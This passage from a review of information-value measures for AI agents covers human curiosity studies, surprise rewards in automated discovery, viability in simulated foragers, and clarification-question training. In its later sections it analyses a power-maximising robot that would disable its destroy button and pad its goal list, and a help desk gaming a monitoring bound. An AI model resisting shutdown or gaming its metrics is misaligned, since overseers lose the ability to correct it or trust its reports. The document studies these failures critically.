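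*Individual differences in information-seeking* (Kelly and Sharot, 2021) tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. In one study, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They also said how useful the rating would be, how they would feel if they did or didn't find out, and how often they thought about the trait, which was the measure of the effect on thinking. Sharot reasons that ideas people frequently think about connect to many others, but frequency is only a rough proxy for understanding.

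All three answers predicted what the 80 people in the analysis wanted to know, with similar average weights: 0.11 for usefulness, 0.12 for feelings and 0.09 for thinking. Feelings were the dominant motive for 27.5% of them, thinking for 26% and usefulness for 20%, while the rest had no clearly dominant one. The researchers also tried adding to the model how confident people were about what each rating would be. This should have improved the fit if people wanted information in proportion to their uncertainty, which is roughly the assumption behind rewarding information gain. But the model with only the three motives fitted better than any alternative.

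The same study treats usefulness and the wish to know as separate answers, and the two also differ in how people behave. *Uncertainty and Denial* (2014) notes that people often want information that can't affect any decision. People also turn down information that could affect one. In a survey that Kelly and Sharot describe, about half of the respondents didn't want to know the calories in their meal options, although a calorie count might persuade someone to order a salad instead of a croissant. About half didn't want to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer, although knowing could prompt earlier screening.

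Sharot and Sunstein write in *Would You Want to Know?* that people sometimes seek too much information and sometimes too little. Judging an amount to be too much or too little requires a standard of useful information other than what people choose. An agent that learned only from people's choices would copy their avoidance of information as well as their curiosity.

### Rewarding a language model for changing its mind

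*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward for information against human ratings. Its system receives a dataset but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis and an analysis to test it, write and run the code, and interpret the result. The system then builds new hypotheses on earlier ones, favouring lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

To measure surprise, the researchers ask a language model whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times before it sees the result and 30 times after. If k of the first 30 answers are "true", the model's belief is Beta(1 + k, 31 − k), the same kind of distribution used earlier for the biased coin. The second 30 answers update this belief. Suppose the model says "true" 24 times before and 3 times after. Its belief changes from Beta(25, 7) to Beta(28, 34), and the expected probability that the hypothesis is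 true falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The divergence is about 11 bits. The search counts this as one surprise because the expected probability crossed 0.5, and it would not count even a large change that stayed on one side of 0.5.

On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods given the same reward. The researchers then compared this reward with three simpler ones, based only on whether the model labeled a hypothesis surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses, scoring interest and usefulness from 0 to 1.

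| Reward | Hypotheses that surprised people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The belief-based reward was much better at finding things that surprised people, but people rated its discoveries no more interesting or useful than the others. Rewarding the model's own judgements of interest and usefulness didn't raise people's ratings either, although a language model's judgements of interest had closely matched the researchers' labels in OMNI.

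Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search, but their questions may have been too easy to say yes to. They asked raters whether knowing if a hypothesis was true "could" be useful to the rater or to science, which is the case for almost any hypothesis about a real dataset. They report how much raters agreed about surprise (0.51 to 0.71, depending on how well the raters knew the subject, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not about interest or usefulness. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether raters disagreed about what was useful or agreed that nearly everything was.

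The survey behind the surprise result asked people how likely they thought each hypothesis was, not whether the result surprised them, so the researchers apparently counted a surprise when someone's belief conflicted with the result. The model's surprise depends on a similar comparison, which may be part of why it matched people's surprise so well. The paper describes the raters as domain experts, but they were workers on the recruitment site Prolific with a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical subject, not necessarily the dataset's. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who said they knew the subject well were surprised by 62% of the discoveries, a rate similar to everyone else's.

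In a February 2026 update, the researchers replaced the divergence, a reward measured in bits, with the change in the average belief, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret.

### Surprises that earlier findings gave away

The original system compared every result with the model's beliefs from before the search began, so after finding that education predicts income in one region, it could count the same pattern in a neighboring region as a new surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before measuring its beliefs. Across five datasets, this produced a net reduction of about 37% in the number of surprises, since some results became surprising only in light of earlier ones.

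Specialists in neuroscience and social science checked a sample of the hypotheses. They judged that 13 of the 44 neuroscience results the original system had classed as surprising were largely predictable from earlier findings, as were 8 of the 32 in social science.

After the researchers corrected the reward to measure surprise relative to the system's updated beliefs, the system still found about as many real surprises as before. The number rose by 31% only when they also changed how the system picked its next hypothesis. They removed duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had already made much more or less likely, and favoured those least similar to the ones the system had already tested.

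The follow-up didn't test whether people found the remaining surprises more useful. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears. A second trial confirming that a drug is safe might barely change anyone's beliefs, but a doctor may still want to see it before prescribing the drug.

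## Can a semantic or purpose-based measure be used to train an agent?

Surprise and information gain are poor guides to what people find useful, so measures that refer directly to survival or goals might seem better for training agents. Most of these measures began as theoretical definitions, but researchers have since calculated some of them for simulated systems and trained agents on a few.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

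Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability framework to a simulated animal searching for food. The animal moves at a constant speed and burns fuel. When food comes within four units, a sensor detects its direction and the animal turns toward it. The animal collects any food within one unit and dies when its fuel runs out. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

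The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the reported direction. At noise level η, the error is at most η × 180 degrees either way, and each reading carries log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

Mild noise hardly mattered, but beyond a threshold lifetimes fell sharply. The threshold follows from geometry:

sin(πη) = (collecting distance) / (sensing distance) = 1/4

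This gives an error of 14.5 degrees, or 3.6 bits per reading. The forager always reaches the food when the error is smaller than this, though it may walk slightly farther, but it sometimes walks past the food when the error is larger. Foragers with good sensors lived for about 750 time steps, 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel lasts. For a forager with a useless sensor, the researchers' formula gives a lifetime of about 40 steps. The error threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed or the way it searched.

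The forager followed fixed rules, so this experiment used viability only to measure an agent, not to train one. Rewarding an agent for its lifetime would be easy, but that is an ordinary task reward. Rewarding it for viability value, the difference between its actual lifetime and its lifetime with scrambled information, would be worse. In this model, a fast enough forager finds so much food that it almost never starves, even with a useless sensor. An agent rewarded for the difference would have a reason to avoid such conditions, where it would no longer depend on its information.

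### What the designer still has to choose

Later studies have also mostly used the framework for measurement. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) simulated a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and found a similar pattern. As the bacterium's sensing got worse, its survival barely changed at first, then dropped significantly. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, describes work on networks and proposals for experiments with synthetic cells and a flow reactor. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a framework for studying life and agency, still treats viability as a possible extension that needs further observations.

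Anyone who applies the framework has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | In the foraging model | If the system were Ana |
|---|---|---|
| System | One forager | Ana alone, or her household |
| Viability | Expected lifetime | Lifespan, health or something else |
| Timescale | Until the forager dies | Anything from a tenth of a second to a century |
| Information | What a reading gives about the nearest food | One forecast, or everything she knows |
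| Scrambling | Errors in the reported direction | Blurring messages or swapping them |
| Starting point | Half a tank of fuel, food scattered at random | Her present circumstances |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves suggest a range of timescales for people. A shouted warning matters within a second, while information about asbestos in the walls may matter only after decades.

*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) measures how much a system's future changes, in any respect, as a result of scrambling. Someone still has to choose the timescale and what to scramble, and because the measure has no viability function, it doesn't distinguish changes that help from changes that harm.

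The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. Sowinski and colleagues warn that the full set of correlations between a realistic system and its environment may be impossible to compute. They considered only the forager's direction, whether it had a target, and the nearest piece of food, yet one set of parameters took about 8,000 hours of processor time. If an agent were learning, the calculation would have to be updated as its behaviour changed.

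Finding out which information matters is harder still. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method compares ways of grouping states of the environment, and there are more than 50 trillion ways to group just 20 states. Sowinski and colleagues avoided this search by adjusting a single noise level. That showed how precise the sensor had to be, but it couldn't pick out the useful part of a large memory. To apply the measure to a person, the designer would also need a simulator good enough to predict how long that person would live with scrambled information, since nobody could run the experiment on them.

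### What survival leaves out

Suppose Ana's brother disappeared years ago, and a letter arrives explaining what happened to him. If someone swapped it for a letter meant for another family, she would probably live just as long, so the letter has almost no viability value. Yet she might give up a lifetime of weather forecasts to read it. Much of what a well-fed person knows is like the forager's extra precision, in that losing it wouldn't shorten their life.

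An assistant trained to maximise Ana's lifespan could also work against her wishes. If she wanted to climb a dangerous mountain, it would have a reason to hide the route. Survival makes more sense as a constraint, since most people want an assistant that won't get them killed. But this constraint doesn't help the assistant choose among the many safe things it could tell her.

Researchers can replace survival with a purpose they care about. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated cancer treatment. It bases "viability" on the drug's dose-response curve, so viability measures how well the treatment works. Any part of the dose that could be removed with little change in the effect counts as meaningless. This is the closest of these applications to a design objective, and it can help avoid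 waste. However, the system in the model is a cancer cell, and the purpose belongs to the people treating the patient.

### What a robot would do with a list of goals

Goal-attainment capability, the chance that a person would reach a goal if they pursued it, covers more of what people want than survival does. Heitzig and Potham simulated the robot that fetched a key, and also worked out mathematically how a robot that maximises their measure of human power would behave in several simple situations.

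One result concerns menus. A robot that maximises channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers fewer, because its model of people includes their mistakes. If β measures how reliably someone picks the option they want, and the exponent in the formula for power is 2, the best number of options is about

k = e^β − 1

For β = 2, this is about six options. The person then picks the option they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they would pick it only 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits.

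The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose someone gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks them to confirm, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, their capability rises to 0.964. Asking for a second confirmation would lower it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces capability more than preventing a few more mistakes raises it. The robot would also make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

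These are sensible habits, and nobody had to program them separately. But in most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analysed, the robot would also disable a button that destroys it. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless people were too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much power while it was paused. The robot would disable the destroy button because their example assumes people have more power with the robot than without it. Someone might want to destroy a robot because this assumption is false, and a faulty robot that overestimated its usefulness would have the strongest reason to resist. As with deception, Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this behaviour is undesirable, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

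All of these results depend on the robot's model of human behaviour. If the robot assumes β is 3, it will offer 19 options. Someone whose real β is 1 would then get what they want 13% of the time, compared with 73% if the robot had offered two. Overestimating people's abilities also raises the robot's estimate of their power, so a training process that favours high estimates could favour models that overstate those abilities. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models and lists of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

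The robot could abuse the list of goals in a similar way. If Ana can reach any of four rooms, she has 2 bits of power. Suppose the robot adds four goals that will be met whatever she does, such as the building still standing tonight. The formula now gives her 3 bits, though her situation hasn't changed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a system maximising capability could exploit the choice of goals. Fixing the list in advance would stop the robot from editing it, but the robot could still concentrate on goals that the list happens to split into many separate entries.

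### Combining bits with task success

Other researchers keep the task reward and use information to help the agent learn. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to handle vague requests, such as booking "a flight next week". The agent asks a simulated user for details and then acts on the reply.

InfoPO rewards each question by how much the reply changes the agent's next action. Suppose the agent asks which day the user wants to fly, hears "Tuesday" and searches for Tuesday flights. InfoPO compares the probability of that search after the reply "Tuesday" with its probability if the reply had been "No information found". If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. (The actual reward averages the gain over the action's tokens.) The agent would get the same 3 bits if it had misunderstood which Tuesday the user meant.

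The task reward is meant to catch such mistakes. The agent attempts each task five times and learns by comparing the results. Early in training, all five attempts got the same score in 31% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, so the agent could learn nothing from comparing them. InfoPO gives the information reward the most weight in these cases and reduces it as the scores start to differ. The table shows average scores across 13 measures of task performance.

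| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best rival training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO with a fixed weight on information | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The information reward clearly helped when combined with the task reward. Without the task reward, most of the improvement disappeared, and Qwen3-4B ended up slightly worse than before training. Kong and colleagues also checked whether the agent was earning the information reward by asking vague, open-ended questions. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were generic. Generic questions became much more common when the weight on the information reward was held constant.

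They also proved that an agent must gather a minimum amount of information to reliably identify what a user wants, though gathering that much doesn't guarantee success. This minimum has the same formula as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lower bound on goal revelation.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) ties the information reward more closely to the task. It rewards a question if the reply makes a separate model more confident of the correct answer. The agent can't raise its reward by changing that model, which is fixed during training, but the method requires someone to supply the correct answer.

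### Training on the value of information

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained an agent on the value of information. In their example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't, even though the answer would reveal something about the user.

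To estimate a question's value, the researchers pause a simulated conversation and continue it several times. In some continuations the agent asks the question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average task success between the two groups. This measures what the answer is worth to the agent as it currently is, so a question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer. Howard's formula instead assumes a decision-maker who makes the best use of every answer. Because the value changes as the agent learns, the researchers keep measuring it.

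CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its largest lead was in travel planning, where it scored 63.7%, compared with 35.4% for InfoPO and 43.8% for a method based on *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). The gap with InfoPO may be exaggerated, because Kong and colleagues had reported 58.9% for InfoPO with the same base model in the same environment. Other leads were small, such as 48.4% against InfoPO's 46.3% on requests with missing details.

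A more controlled test changed only how the system chose which questions to try during training. Choosing by estimated value improved results in all six settings. Choosing by information gain improved them in four but lowered them on airline and telecom tasks, by 3.3 and 2.0 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to finish the task.

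An agent can also use the value of information without being trained on it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate what the user might want, how they might answer a question and how much their answer would improve the result. The system asked only if the expected improvement was worth the user's trouble. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often answered first and let them correct it.

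These results are the best evidence that a purpose-based measure can guide an agent in practice, but they rely on simulated users whose goals the researchers already knew. CLEAT needs to replay the same conversation with the same user, which is hard to do with a real person, and its measure of success comes from the benchmark. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system needs a model of the user and another that scores the results.

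### Measuring without rewarding

A measure that is unsafe to maximise can still be useful for checking a system. The bound on goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would calculate from a service's logs needs only two statistics. The first, P, is how often people achieve the goal they pursued. The second, K, is the average number of listed goals that each session satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. If there are N goals, a goal picked at random is satisfied with probability K/N. The bound is the divergence between the two success rates:

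P · log₂( P / (K/N) ) + (1 − P) · log₂( (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) )

Suppose the online help desk in Ana's building handles ten kinds of request. Tenants get what they came for 70% of the time, and each session satisfies two of the ten on average, which gives a bound of 0.84 bits. After an update, the help desk does five of the ten in every session, whatever the tenant asks for. Success rises to 75%, but the bound falls to 0.19 bits.

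The fall in the bound is a warning that tenants may have less say over what happens, even though the success rate alone suggests that the update worked. The manager can then find out whether tenants mind. They may not mind if the extra services are free and harmless.

If the help desk were trained to raise the bound, it could persuade a tenant who wants a refund to record the request as a question about refunds, which is easier to satisfy. It could also split one failed session into several short ones that count as successes. The logs would then show tenants gaining control when they were actually losing it. Mistakes in the logs were mostly accidental before training, but training would reward the system for producing mistakes that raise its score. This is why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring only.

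Keeping a measure out of the reward formula only partly protects it. If the manager tries 50 versions of the help desk and keeps the one with the highest bound, the manager is still selecting for whatever raises the bound. Occasionally interviewing tenants would provide a check that doesn't depend on the same logs.

### Where human goals enter

These methods all still need human goals, but in different forms. Lekić and colleagues put the goal into the viability function. InfoPO and CLEAT take it from a score for the finished task, which is easy to obtain when a program can check the answer but hard when the result matters to someone years later. OMNI used a language model to supply human judgement.

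Heitzig and Potham's robot needs the least information about any particular person. It can help Ana without knowing which room she wants, as long as rooms are on its list of possible goals. This is an advantage for an assistant that serves strangers, but it makes omissions from the list hard to notice. If the list left out hearing news of a missing brother, the robot would calculate no loss of power when the letter was lost, and its score would give no sign of the problem.
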